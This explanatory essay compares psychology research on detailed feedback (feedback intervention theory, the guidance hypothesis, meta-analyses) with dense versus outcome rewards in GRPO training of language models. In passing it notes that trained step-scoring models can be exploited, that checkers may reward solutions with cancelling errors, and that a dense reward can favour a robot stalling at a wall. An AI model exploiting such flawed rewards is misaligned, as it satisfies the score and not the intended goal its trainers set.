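# When more detailed feedback makes learners worse, and what it means for dense rewards

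## What detailed feedback and dense rewards are

Feedback is information about an attempt that a learner can use to change the next one. A piano teacher gives feedback by stopping a pupil at a wrong note, and a driving examiner gives it by reporting the result at the end of the test. Since the early twentieth century, psychologists have studied how much feedback people should get and in what form.

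Machine learning has a version of the same problem. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program or another model scores its attempts, and training makes the behaviour behind the high scores more likely. Engineers can score either the final result alone or every step on the way to it. Feedback helps people on average, but some experiments, on people and on models, have found that more detailed feedback made them perform worse, at least once the feedback stopped or the task changed.

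### What "more" feedback can mean

Feedback frequency is the share of practice attempts that receive feedback. A tutor who comments on every fifth answer gives feedback at a frequency of 20%. Feedback specificity is how precisely a comment identifies what was wrong and what to do instead. "Wrong" is not very specific, while "you forgot to carry the 1 in the tens column" is very specific. Feedback can also come sooner, seconds after an answer instead of days. Elaborated feedback gives reasons, while simpler feedback only marks an answer right or wrong or supplies the correct one.

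Valerie Shute's *Focus on Formative Feedback* (2007) reviewed more than a hundred publications and ranked types of feedback roughly by complexity. The lowest level is no feedback at all, followed by verification, which tells learners only whether their answer is right or wrong. The next levels are giving the correct answer, letting learners try again, and error-flagging, which marks where a mistake is without correcting it. Various kinds of explanation follow, and the most complex type is tutoring feedback that combines verification, error-flagging and hints on how to proceed.

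Shute treats "specific" and "elaborated" as nearly the same thing, and remarks that the literature's notion of specificity is vague. But feedback can be one without the other. "The answer is 33" tells the pupil exactly what they should have written without explaining anything. A page on the theory of percentages explains a lot, but doesn't address the pupil's mistake. An experimenter who makes the messages longer can easily change several of these dimensions at once, which is one reason results in this field are hard to compare.

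### Practice, retention and transfer

Suppose a school teaches two classes to solve percentage problems on a computer. In class A, every mistake brings up a message with the faulty step and its correction. In class B, pupils see only "right" or "wrong". The numbers are invented:

| Share of problems solved | Class A (detailed messages) | Class B (right or wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Last practice session, feedback on | 90% | 70% |
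| Same kind of problem a week later, feedback off | 72% | 71% |
| New kind of problem, feedback off | 45% | 60% |

A teacher who saw only the top row would buy the detailed messages for the whole school. The middle row suggests that both classes learned the task about equally well, and that class A had relied on the messages for part of its work. Class B is well ahead in the bottom row, perhaps because its pupils had to find their own mistakes and so learned how to check any kind of solution.

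Practice performance is how well a learner does while the feedback is present. A retention test is a later test on the same task without the feedback, and a transfer test uses a changed or new task, also without it. Schmidt and Bjork (1992), in *New Conceptualizations of Practice*, made the classic argument for measuring practice performance separately from retention and transfer. Practice conditions can have lasting effects on what a person is able to do, as well as temporary effects, such as improvement from feedback or decline from fatigue. Practice scores mix the two, so experimenters have to wait until the temporary effects have worn off and then test groups that practised differently under the same conditions. This seldom happens outside the laboratory, since instructors watch their trainees practise and often never see them afterwards. Asking trainees which schedule they prefer is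 no substitute for a later test, because in a study of keyboard training that Schmidt and Bjork cite, people learned least from the schedules they liked best.

Reversals like the one in the table do occur and can be large. Schmidt and Bjork describe an experiment in which Landauer and Bjork (1978) had people learn names and then recall each name three times. When the three attempts were back to back, people got about 95% right in practice and 33% half an hour later. With four or five other items between attempts, they got only about 43% right in practice but 41% on the later test. The experiment varied the spacing of practice, not the feedback, so it shows only that practice scores can be this misleading. Shute describes an experiment on feedback by Phye and Sanders (1994), which used verbal analogies. Giving learners the correct answer clearly beat general advice on a retention task but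 made no significant difference on a transfer task. If the experiment had tested only retention, the more specific feedback would have looked better overall.

In these designs, the group that practised with little feedback may do better on a test without feedback merely because the test resembles its practice. Shea and Morgan (1979) addressed the same problem when they compared drilling one arm movement at a time with practising several in random order. They tested each group under both arrangements. The random-order group did better on both tests, though by much less when the test was a drill, so familiarity could not be the whole explanation.

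### How a language model learns from reward

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The policy is the rule that chooses the next token. Here the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible next token given the prompt and the text so far. A rollout is one complete attempt sampled from the policy, such as a whole solution to a mathematics problem. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, puts the length of a rollout at about 500 tokens for school arithmetic and more than 30,000 for hard competition problems. Models that work as agents, using tools over many turns, routinely produce 100,000 or more.

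An outcome reward is a single reward for the final result of a rollout. In mathematics it is usually 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not.

The step from reward to learning is the policy-gradient update. For each token in a rollout, calculus yields the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters so that this token becomes more likely in this context. Training multiplies that direction by a number, the token's credit, and adds up the results:

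update = sum over tokens of (credit × direction that makes the token more likely)

A positive credit makes the token more likely next time and a negative one makes it less likely, as Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A larger credit, whether positive or negative, changes the token's probability more. The reward affects the model only through the credit's sign and size.

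What remains is to choose the credits. A widely used method is GRPO, group relative policy optimization, which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy attempts the same problem several times, and GRPO scores each rollout against the others in the group:

A = (R − mean R) / std R

R is the rollout's reward, and A is its advantage. If two of eight rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct rollout then gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each incorrect one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. (Some versions, such as the worked example in Hugging Face's course, use the sample standard deviation, which would make these +1.62 and −0.54.) A correct rollout gets a larger advantage when successes are rarer, about +2.65 if it is the only correct one of the eight. If all eight are correct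 or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Every token in a rollout gets the same credit. In a failed solution of 500 tokens, each token gets −0.58, whether it is part of the mistake or part of a correct opening.

### One number per rollout, or one per step

A dense reward is given at many points within a rollout. A process reward is a dense reward that grades the steps of a solution, and a token-level signal gives each token its own reward or target. All three are attempts at credit assignment, which means working out which actions caused a good or bad result.

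Say the problem is the price of a 40-dollar coat after a 25% discount and then 10% tax. One of the six failed rollouts computes the discount (10), subtracts it (30), computes the tax (3), and then adds 30 and 3 to get 34. Suppose we also know the policy's chance of finishing correctly from each point. It starts at 0.25, in line with two successes in eight, rises with every sound step and drops to zero with the slip. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, write the credit under a dense reward as the rollout's advantage plus a term that varies within the rollout. In one of the rewards they test, that term is the change in the estimated chance of success. With invented chances, the credits come out like this:

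| Step | Chance of success, before → after | Credit, outcome reward only | Credit with the change added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount is 10 | 0.25 → 0.40 | −0.58 | −0.43 |
| Price is 30 | 0.40 → 0.70 | −0.58 | −0.28 |
| Tax is 3 | 0.70 → 0.90 | −0.58 | −0.38 |
| Total is 34 | 0.90 → 0 | −0.58 | −1.48 |

Most of the blame now falls on the addition. The three sound steps still have negative credit, though less of it, and all three turn positive only if the engineer multiplies the changes by about four before adding them. *DeepSeekMath* uses a different rule, which sets a token's credit to the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and every later one. If the three sound steps scored +0.5 each and the slip −2, the credits would be −0.5, −1, −1.5 and −2, and the tax calculation would get three times the blame of the discount, though both are correct. So even with an accurate grade for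 each step, somebody still has to decide how to turn grades into credit, and different rules give different results.

Methods differ in how they produce these grades. Singh and colleagues estimate the chance of success from a given point by having the policy finish the solution several times and counting how often it gets the right answer. Other methods use a process reward model, which is trained to score each step, or on-policy distillation, which trains a student on its own rollouts to match a teacher's probabilities at every token.

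In the terms used for human feedback, a dense reward mainly adds specificity. Frequency, as psychologists define it, is already 100% because every rollout gets a score. The feedback also doesn't come sooner in the sense that matters to a pupil, because GRPO changes the policy only after it has finished writing. On Shute's ladder, an outcome reward is verification, a step score is error-flagging, and a teacher's probabilities come close to supplying the correct answer, but none of these is an explanation.

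### The case for finer feedback

*On-Policy Distillation*, an article by the AI company Thinking Machines, compares learning from outcome rewards to learning chess without a coach. The player finds out who won but has to guess which moves mattered. A coach who graded every move would spare the player most of the guessing.

An outcome reward penalizes the good steps in a failed solution, but those steps can still be rewarded overall if they also appear in successful ones. Suppose that five of the eight rollouts in the earlier example set the problem up correctly, the two successes and three of the failures. The correct set-up then receives a total of 2 × 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, or about +1.73, while the faulty set-up in the other three failures receives −1.73. Comparing rollouts thus separates the good set-up from the faulty one without anyone grading individual steps. The comparison is noisy, however,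 because in a small group a good step may happen to appear mostly in failures. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) attributes the high variance of such updates to giving every token the same signal. The problem gets worse as rollouts get longer. Zhang calls uniform credit a crude approximation that works for shorter rollouts, and gives the example of an agent whose one wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it.

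The other argument is that outcome rewards carry little information. When an answer is either right or wrong, the reward carries at most one bit, and less when the result is predictable. If the policy succeeds a quarter of the time, it carries about 0.81 bits. In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman gives a short proof that the update cannot contain more information about the reward than this. The update is the product of a direction, which depends only on the model and the text it wrote, and a number called the advantage. Only the advantage depends on the reward, so the update carries no more information about the reward than the advantage does, however long the rollout. By this count, the 5.3 million rollouts that trained the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about 0.66 megabytes, less than most phone photographs. Schulman adds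 that the limit may apply only to policy-gradient methods and is not fundamental to reinforcement learning.

More detailed feedback can carry far more information. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) puts a score from 1 to 10 at about 3.3 bits, and a channel that can specify each of 1,024 tokens, from a vocabulary of 150,000, at about 17,600 bits. These figures are upper limits. A grader that always gave the same score would provide no information, even if it scored a thousand steps.

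*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) tries to explain why outcome rewards work very well, sometimes with visible gains after ten updates, even though they carry few bits of information. The essay proposes that those few bits all concern success at the task, while a loss on every token supplies many more bits that mostly concern something else, such as the exact wording in the middle of a solution. The essay is openly speculative, and its explanation depends heavily on an assumption, stated in a footnote, that the reward is perfectly specified. That assumption fails when, for example, a checker tests only the final number and so gives full marks to a solution whose two mistakes cancel out.

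Dense rewards require designers to specify more, so there is more to get wrong. *VeriGate* (2026) contrasts outcome rewards, which are sparse but reliable when the checker is trustworthy, with step scores from trained models, which can be biased and open to exploitation. In robotics, designers often reward a robot at every moment for its straight-line closeness to a target. But there is rarely a straight path, as Shuyuan Zhang (2025) points out in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*. If a wall stands between the robot and the target, the robot still gets a precise reward at every instant, but the reward is higher for staying at the wall than for going around it.

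Each of those numbers still changes the robot's behaviour. Training applies whatever credits it is given, informative or not, so a denser reward always puts more pressure on the policy. The source of the extra numbers determines whether they also add information about the intended goal, which is what the designers want the learner to pursue. Class A's helpful messages raise the same question of when more feedback adds information about that goal and when it only adds pressure.

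## How often feedback harms people, and what it does to attention

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists assumed that feedback almost always helps. Their theory was Edward Thorndike's law of effect, on which good news reinforces correct behaviour, bad news punishes incorrect behaviour, and both therefore improve performance. It also implied that feedback should work better the more specific it is. (The policy-gradient update comes close to a literal version of this law.)

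The evidence was mixed from the start. Thorndike himself noted in 1913 that school grades can impede learning, and he blamed their vagueness and the comparison with other pupils. *Feedback Interventions* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1998) describes how later authors overlooked such results. For example, a much-cited 1956 review by Ammons discussed Pressey's work on a mechanical device that immediately showed students whether their multiple-choice answers were correct. Ammons reported that the device usually improved learning, but ignored Pressey's finding that it sometimes made learning worse, including for Russian vocabulary.

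### More than a third of the effects were negative

Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi had already pooled the evidence in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996), a meta-analysis, or statistical summary of many studies. They define a feedback intervention as giving people information about how they performed a task, such as school grades or appraisals at work. Each comparison measured the difference between people who received such information and people who did not, in standard deviations (d).

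The meta-analysis covered 607 effect sizes and 23,663 observations. The mean effect was d = 0.41, which puts the average person with feedback ahead of about 66% of the people without it. But in more than a third of the comparisons, the people who received feedback did worse.

Small experiments sometimes get the sign of an effect wrong by chance, but not often enough to explain how many of these effects were negative. The 607 comparisons average about 39 observations each. If feedback had the same true benefit of 0.41 everywhere, and each experiment split 39 people into two equal groups, the measured effects would have a standard deviation of about 0.32, and roughly one in ten would fall below zero. The actual share was more than three times that. This check is rough, because the real experiments differed in size and the smallest would show negative effects by chance more often, but Kluger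 and DeNisi's own analysis also ruled out sampling error as the explanation.

Feedback can help on average and still often do harm because its effects vary so much. If the effects follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.41 and a third of them are below zero, their standard deviation must be about 0.95. Removing the variation due to chance, which has a standard deviation of 0.32, leaves about 0.9 for real differences between situations (√(0.95² − 0.32²) ≈ 0.9). With that spread, about 32% of effects are still below zero. On these assumptions, someone who introduces feedback in a new setting, knowing only the average, has about a one in three chance of making performance worse.

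Kluger and DeNisi found that news of failure and news of success had about the same effect on average, which suggests that criticism alone doesn't explain why feedback harms people. They suggest that people respond to feedback in two ways at once. A larger gap between result and goal, in either direction, raises arousal and the number of thoughts about the task. The other response depends on the direction of the gap. The further people are above the goal, the more pleasant they find it and the more their thoughts wander to other things. On a creative task, for example, the two responses could cancel out if pleasant feelings help and arousal hurts. They offer this as an initial explanation that still needs testing.

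Feedback lowered performance in a third of the comparisons between groups, which doesn't mean that it harmed a third of people. Each comparison was with no feedback, so the figure doesn't show whether detailed feedback does worse than brief feedback. The outcome was also performance, which can differ from what people retain.

### Self, task and detail

Kluger and DeNisi's explanation for the spread, feedback intervention theory, is about where feedback directs attention. Shute sets it out in five steps:

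1. People regulate their behaviour by comparing feedback with a goal or standard. A gap between the two motivates them to act.
2. Goals form a hierarchy. Goals about the self, such as being good at mathematics, are at the top. Doing well at the task as a whole is in the middle, and the details of how to do it are at the bottom.
3. Attention is limited, and only the gaps that receive attention affect behaviour.
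4. Attention normally rests around the middle of the hierarchy.
5. Feedback moves attention, and thereby changes behaviour.

The theory's central prediction is that feedback helps less the closer it brings attention to the self. Thinking about oneself takes mental capacity away from the task and stirs up feelings that can interfere with it. Suppose a pupil gets four out of ten in a test on percentages. "You came 23rd out of 25" moves attention up to the self, and the pupil may close the gap by deciding that mathematics doesn't matter. "Four right, try for six next time" keeps attention on the task, and "You took the 10% from the old price instead of the new one" moves it down to a detail.

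If anything, this theory supports giving detailed comments, as long as they are about the work. It does not explain how detail does harm.

Kluger and DeNisi tested the theory by looking for moderators, which are features of the feedback or the task that go with larger or smaller effects. The table lists the moderators in Shute's summary, with a judgement on how well attention explains each.

| Feature | Benefit of feedback | Does attention to the self or task account for it? |
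|---|---|---|
| Feedback discourages the learner | Smaller | Yes |
| Feedback threatens self-esteem | Smaller | Yes |
| Feedback contains praise | Smaller | Yes |
| Instructor gives it aloud | Smaller | Plausibly |
| Computer gives it | Larger | Plausibly |
| It reports change from the learner's own earlier results | Larger | Yes |
| It gives the correct answer | Larger | Yes |
| It comes with a goal | Larger | Yes |
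| Messages are frequent | Larger | Not obviously |
| Task is complex | Smaller | Partly |
| Task is physical | Smaller | No |
| Task is a memory task | Larger | No |
| Task is about following a procedure | Smaller | No |

The result on praise is the most informative because the law of effect gives no reason to expect it. Praise is good news, but according to the attention theory, it also directs attention to the self, which undermines the benefit. However, six of these moderators, including praise and threats to self-esteem, became significant only after Kluger and DeNisi excluded studies they considered biased. The moderator analyses also compare different studies, and those that use praise may differ from the rest in other ways.

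Experiments can avoid that problem. As Shute describes, McColskey and Leary (1985) told people they had done well or badly on an anagram test, compared either with others or with their own known ability. Comparison with their own ability led people to expect more of themselves and to attribute their results more to effort. This fits the theory, but it shows a change in what people believed and doesn't establish that their performance changed.

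The theory does not explain the bottom rows of the table. Kluger and DeNisi say they cannot tell which features of a task make feedback on tennis work differently from feedback on managing employees. They suggest that attention to the self takes capacity away from a hard task but may improve performance on an easy one, much as an audience does. If so, the usual kind of feedback helps least on hard tasks, where people most need it.

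A single score can also hide opposite effects. In a 1996 master's thesis that Kluger and DeNisi cite, Kairi asked people to pick which of three lights was furthest from the other two. When an experimenter sat beside them, people moved their hand to the light faster but took longer to start moving, although the delay was not statistically significant. Kairi varied the presence of an onlooker, not feedback, so this is at most a hint about why feedback effects are so hard to determine.

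Two questions the theory leaves open matter most for the comparison with dense rewards: how specific feedback should be and how often it should be given. Kluger and DeNisi report that the evidence does not consistently support either the idea that more specific feedback is better or the fallback idea that moderate specificity is best. Frequent messages were associated with larger performance benefits, but experiments on motor learning show a different pattern once the feedback stops.

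The harm that comes from attention to the self is probably specific to people, because a model has no self-esteem for a bad score to threaten. GRPO also applies every credit it computes, so it has no equivalent of a person failing to notice a gap between their performance and the standard. Kluger and DeNisi's practical advice is more relevant to models. They recommend giving feedback only together with a clear goal, because otherwise the recipient's goals may not be the ones the provider intended. Reward designers face that risk too, and they can't remove it by telling the policy what they meant, because the credits alone determine what the update reinforces.

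### The averages favour explanations

Later meta-analyses do not support a general warning against detail. *The effect of feedback on academic achievement in technology-rich learning environments (TREs)* (Cai, Gui and colleagues, 2023) pooled 182 effect sizes from 61 studies of feedback in settings such as tutoring software, simulations and educational games. The average benefit over no feedback was g = 0.44 (g is d with a correction for small samples). Clearing House Unterricht's *Lernen in technologiegestützten Lernumgebungen* (2026), a Technical University of Munich review for teachers, notes that Wisniewski and colleagues (2020) found a similar figure, 0.48, in a meta-analysis of 435 studies.

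The average differed by type of feedback, as Clearing House Unterricht reports:

| Type of feedback | Average benefit over no feedback (g) | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 0.23 | 7 |
| Correct answer | 0.36 | 12 |
| Hints or demonstrations for the next step | 0.39 | 7 |
| Prompts to monitor one's own thinking | 0.52 | 7 |
| Explanation of why the answer is right or wrong | 0.69 | 14 |

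Another 13 studies mixed several types of feedback and had an average effect of 0.37. The average student given right-or-wrong marks did better than about 59% of students without feedback, and the average student given explanations did better than about 75%.

Kramarski and Zeichner (2001) illustrates the fourth row. In that study, 186 eleventh-graders took a computer-based mathematics unit. One group saw messages such as "try again" or "very good". The other got questions, such as how a problem resembled or differed from problems they had solved before. Such a question is elaborated feedback but not specific feedback, because it gives the student a way to look for the mistake without identifying it.

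These rows come from different studies, with different subjects and students, so some of the gaps between them may not be due to feedback. Comparisons within the same study are more reliable, and Clearing House Unterricht reports that these also favoured elaborated over simple feedback. Explanations beat hints by 0.37 and beat prompts about one's own thinking by 0.23. Giving the correct answer beat right-or-wrong marks by 0.69, about five times the gap of 0.13 in the table. Because that discrepancy is so large, and some of the direct comparisons rest on only a few studies, the order of the types is probably more reliable than the exact numbers.

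Neither the timing of feedback nor adapting it to the individual student made a significant difference, though designers of learning software worry about both. Immediate feedback averaged 0.41 and delayed feedback 0.56, while adapted feedback averaged 0.37 and feedback that was the same for everyone 0.46. The setting did matter, as did the type of feedback. Feedback averaged 0.70 in courses that combined online work with classroom teaching and 0.36 in courses that were entirely online.

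None of this contradicts the finding of frequent harm, because better feedback can make negative effects less common without eliminating them. The 95% confidence interval that Cai and colleagues give, 0.324 to 0.555, shows only the uncertainty about their average. The effects of individual studies vary far more, so the interval is not the range of benefits that schools can expect. If the true effects of explanations averaged 0.69 but varied as much as those in the 1996 meta-analysis, with a standard deviation of about 0.9, about 22% of them would still be negative. With half that spread, the share would be about 6%.

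According to Clearing House Unterricht, the meta-analysis also did not separate results by type of outcome, so its averages don't show whether retention, transfer or both improved. Studies that test transfer directly are needed to tell whether explanations produce it.

### Long and complicated messages

Even if explanations are the best type of feedback on average, the studies that Shute reviews do not show that longer explanations work better. Schimmel (1983) pooled 15 experiments on computer-based and programmed instruction and found no significant relation between the amount of information in the feedback and its effect. Sleeman and colleagues (1989) ran three studies with human tutors in algebra. Some tutors diagnosed and addressed each pupil's error, while others just retaught the correct procedure. Both methods beat no tutoring, but diagnosis, which takes much more work, did no better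 than reteaching. An earlier study by Swan (1983) had found that pointing out errors and showing their consequences worked better than reteaching, so the evidence on this is mixed.

The main evidence of actual harm comes from Kulhavy and colleagues (1985). College students in their study read a 2,400-word passage, answered 16 multiple-choice questions about it and got one of four kinds of feedback. The simplest showed whether the answer was right and gave the correct one. The most complex also explained why the wrong answer was wrong and showed where in the passage to find the right one. As the feedback became more complex, students corrected fewer of their errors and learned less efficiently.

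That evidence is weaker than it appears. The efficiency measure related final test scores to the time students spent studying the feedback, which put longer messages at a disadvantage. Shute cites the experiment both as a case where more information made no difference and as a case where it did harm. The task may also matter. When a question is about a passage the student has just read, the correct answer could be nearly all there is to learn, and an explanation mostly adds reading.

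According to Shute, long feedback can hurt because many learners stop paying attention to a message that is too long or complicated, and because extra material dilutes the useful part. Since people can take in only so much, detail can hurt even when it isn't wrong or misleading. Shute also suggests that the amount of information may matter less than its content, such as whether it tells learners about the goal and how close they are to it.

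Learners also differ in how much detail they need. In Hanna (1976), high-ability students scored best with plain right-or-wrong feedback, low-ability students scored best with elaborated feedback, and students in the middle did equally well with either. A class average would hide these differences. The result also qualifies Kluger and DeNisi's remark that feedback does least for those who need it most. They were describing typical feedback, and Hanna's low-ability students did benefit when the feedback explained more.

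Bangert-Drowns and colleagues (1991), in a meta-analysis of 40 studies that Shute summarizes, found that feedback helped when learners thought about it. It could inhibit learning when they were able to see the answer before searching their memory, because they then had no reason to search.

### Does detailed feedback draw learners to the surface?

A more specific worry is that detailed feedback leads people to fix whatever is easy to point out. Attention is limited, so a student whose essay comes back with twelve spelling mistakes underlined and one comment about the argument may spend the evening on spelling. Older writing software made this more likely because it mainly gave feedback on grammar and spelling. The worry shares the premise of limited attention with feedback intervention theory, but it conflicts with the theory's main prediction that attention to details of the task, such as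 spelling, helps.

Scherer, Graham and Busse provide the most relevant numbers in *Can algorithm-based feedback help students to write better?* (2026), a meta-analysis of 33 studies from 2011 to 2024. The students were at secondary school or university, wrote in one of five European languages, and got feedback from tools that ranged from grammar checkers to generative AI. The meta-analysis separates surface-level outcomes, such as grammar and spelling, from deep-level ones, such as structure, content and coherence. It also separates tests straight after the intervention from later ones:

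| Outcome | Straight after (g) | Later (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Surface level (grammar, spelling) | 0.31 | −0.02 |
| Deep level (structure, content, coherence) | 0.31 | 0.54 |

The meta-analysis does not support the claim that the feedback drew students' attention to surface features at the expense of everything else. Surface and deep scores rose equally at first, and only the deep gains lasted. If the claim were true, surface scores should have risen while deep scores stayed flat or fell.

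The results also don't rule out that some kinds of feedback draw attention away from deeper problems. The studies compared students who used a tool with students who did not, and none varied only how detailed the comments were. A tool that commented only on commas might still crowd out thought about the argument. Scherer and colleagues found no significant differences between types of tool, which is some evidence against this, though a pool of 33 studies can easily miss a moderate difference. The deep gains appear to grow from 0.31 to 0.54 on later tests, but usually fewer studies run a later test, and those that do may differ from the rest.

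The surface gains that vanished are the more interesting result for the question of finer feedback. A grammar checker marks the exact word and often supplies the replacement, so a student can accept the correction without learning the rule behind it, then make the same mistake in the next text. Comments on structure are harder to accept with a click, so the student has to do some of the work and perhaps retains more. The meta-analysis did not test this explanation, and it found only small transfer to new writing tasks. If the explanation is right, the problem with the detailed corrections was mainly that the tool did part of the task for students, and where their attention went had little to do with it.

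## Dependence on feedback that is later withdrawn

In 1984, Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter proposed a theory of how learners can come to rely on feedback for part of a task. They had reviewed experiments on knowledge of results, which is feedback about the outcome of a movement, such as how far a throw landed from its target. During practice, people consistently did better with more frequent or more precise feedback. Very few experiments had tested them later without it, and in several of those, the groups that had practiced with more frequent or more precise feedback did worse than the others.

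### The guidance hypothesis

According to the guidance hypothesis, as the theory became known, feedback steers a learner towards the right movement, but the learner can come to rely on being steered. Fujii, Lulic and Chen break it down into three claims in *More Feedback Is Better than Less* (2016):

1. A learner who hears the error after every attempt can correct the next attempt from the message alone. They pay less attention to what they see and feel of their own movement, so they get worse when the messages stop.
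2. Attempts without feedback force learners to use their own senses. They also give learners a chance to connect how a movement felt with the feedback on earlier attempts.
3. Constant feedback encourages people to correct errors that are too small to matter, which makes their movements less stable.

The third effect could arise when people correct for random error. Suppose a person already aims correctly, but their attempts scatter at random around the target time with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds. If they shift their aim after every feedback message by the full size of the last error, each new error is the difference between two random deviations. The scatter then grows to about 28 milliseconds (20 × √2), whereas it would stay at 20 if they ignored the feedback.

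Schmidt and Shapiro (1988), in *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training*, warned the US Army that excellent feedback in training could produce soldiers who shoot well on the range and badly in combat. Recruits on a range can find out where each shot landed, but on a battlefield, dust, smoke or poor light may hide whether they hit anything.

### Fewer messages, later messages and silence about small errors

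The early evidence was seriously flawed because the amount of practice varied along with the frequency of feedback. Ho and Shea (1978) and Johnson, Wicks and Ben-Sira (1981) gave everyone feedback ten times while they learned a simple positioning movement, so people with feedback on every attempt made ten attempts, while people with feedback on 10% of attempts made a hundred. The 10% groups were less accurate during practice but more accurate on a later day without feedback. The extra practice alone could explain this result.

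Schmidt and Shapiro removed this flaw in an experiment with 48 students. The students tried to move a slide along a track in exactly 550 milliseconds, reversing direction twice. Students in two groups made 102 attempts each, with one group learning its time after every attempt and the other after every third attempt. The remaining students made only 34 attempts, all with feedback.

Among the students who made 102 attempts, those who got less feedback made somewhat larger errors in practice. Ten minutes later, without feedback, the two groups were about equally accurate. Two days later, the group that had practised with less feedback was slightly ahead, but the difference was far from significant. The data were also noisy. Two of the groups had exactly the same treatment for the first 34 attempts but still performed differently, which surprised Schmidt and Shapiro. They still concluded from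 the whole project, which included several other experiments, that less frequent feedback slows improvement in practice but improves retention.

The usual citation for halving the frequency is Winstein and Schmidt (1990). Their first experiment found no harm from full feedback. They found an advantage for less feedback when they used fading, which means giving feedback often at first and then less and less. Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer (2007), in *Does Frequent Augmented Feedback Really Degrade Learning?*, list the study with 58 people and an advantage of 0.67 standard deviations. Learners who control their own feedback may fade it unprompted. *Decreasing the proportion of self control trials during the acquisition period* (2011) cites experiments in which they asked for it often early in practice and less later. (Engineers have to make a similar decision about when to withdraw guidance from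 a model in training.)

Summary feedback also delays results without removing any of them, because people complete a set of attempts and then see all the results together. Schmidt, Young and colleagues (1989) tested this on a rapid timed movement, with summaries after every 1, 5, 10 or 15 attempts. They expected a middle length to work best, because the guidance hypothesis also implies that people need some guidance. Instead, longer summaries, up to 15 attempts, generally made performance worse during practice but led to smaller errors on the delayed test. Everyone received a result for every attempt, and the groups differed only in how soon they could use it, so this is one of the cleaner tests of the idea that immediate correction is the problem.

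With bandwidth feedback, learners hear about an error only if it exceeds a set tolerance, so silence means the attempt was good enough. Learners also get feedback less often, which might by itself explain any benefit. To separate the two effects, Lee and Carnahan (1990), in *Bandwidth Knowledge of Results and Motor Learning*, paired each person in the bandwidth group with a "yoked" learner who got feedback equally often, but regardless of their own errors. During practice, the bandwidth group made smaller errors and moved more consistently than the yoked group, and its movements were also more consistent on the retention test. The benefit therefore depended on which errors were reported as well as how often learners got feedback.

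In a golf putting study by Goodwin and Meeuwsen (1995), described by Marschall and colleagues, people who got feedback on every putt did best in practice, but those who got it only when they missed the target distance by more than 10% did best on both later tests.

*Benefits of Bandwidth Feedback in Learning a Complex Gymnastic Skill* (Sadowski, Mastalerz and Niznikowski, 2013) tested something similar in a gym. For sixteen weeks, 30 boys aged about eleven practised a backward somersault out of a round-off, making 640 attempts each. Half of them heard about every error, about 7.9 comments per session. The others heard only about errors in the key positions, about 5.5 comments per session. A week after training ended, judges scored the boys with fewer comments about 7% higher. Dependence may not be the reason, because the boys with fewer comments also knew which errors mattered most, while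 the others had to work that out from a longer list.

Physical guidance is the extreme case, because a learner whose hand is steered to the target has no error to detect. *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning* (Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite, 1994) compared it with feedback about the result, giving each type either frequently or on a faded schedule. Frequent physical guidance led to the worst retention. On a transfer test, learners who had received frequent help of either kind were the least accurate.

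### Structure and scale

Less feedback may help people learn one aspect of a movement but not another. A pianist who plays a tune at half speed keeps its rhythm, which psychologists call relative timing, but changes its total duration, or absolute timing. In *Reducing Knowledge of Results about Relative versus Absolute Timing*, Wulf, Lee and Schmidt (1994) had people practise three movement patterns that shared a rhythm but differed in duration. They gave separate feedback on rhythm and duration, and provided each type on either all or half of the attempts.

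People learned the rhythm of a movement better when they got feedback on it only half the time than when they got it every time. Halving the feedback on the movement's duration made no difference on the retention test, and it made people less accurate when they then had to produce a duration they had never practised. Less frequent feedback therefore helped people learn the structure of the movement but not its scale.

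One possible reason, which the experiment did not test, is that all three patterns had the same rhythm. People could find it by comparing their own attempts, and constant feedback may have made that comparison unnecessary. Durations differed between patterns, so people may have needed more measurements to calibrate them. If so, the ideal frequency of feedback depends on how much a learner could work out without help.

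### The pooled evidence is much weaker

Most of these experiments support the guidance hypothesis, but the picture changes when researchers pool them with studies that found nothing.

Marschall and colleagues combined 40 studies and found that reduced feedback lowered accuracy during practice by 0.21 standard deviations compared with full feedback. It raised accuracy by 0.15 a few minutes after practice, which was not statistically significant, and by 0.22 after a day or more. This is the predicted reversal, but it is small, and three more studies with no effect would bring the delayed benefit below 0.2.

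Such studies very probably exist. Of the 25 studies that reported enough statistics on delayed tests to be included in the analysis, 15 supported the hypothesis. Of the 23 that reported too little, only 4 did. Researchers seem to have left out the statistics mostly when the results didn't support the hypothesis. Marschall and colleagues also give an example of overstated findings. Wulf and Schmidt (1989) reported 23 results, of which six were significant and only one fitted the reversal, and generalized from that one in their discussion.

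The benefit on delayed tests was larger for laboratory tasks (0.38) and after more than 90 practice attempts (0.55), but there was no systematic effect for sports tasks. Golfers, for example, can see where the ball goes, so they may not need to rely on an instructor's feedback even when they get it on every shot.

McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-analysis of the reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning*, screened 1,662 articles and pooled 61 papers with 2,228 participants. They found that giving feedback less often had no significant effect on performance during practice, shortly afterwards or on delayed tests, and that the effect did not change significantly between these times. Results varied a lot between studies, but none of the study features they examined explained why.

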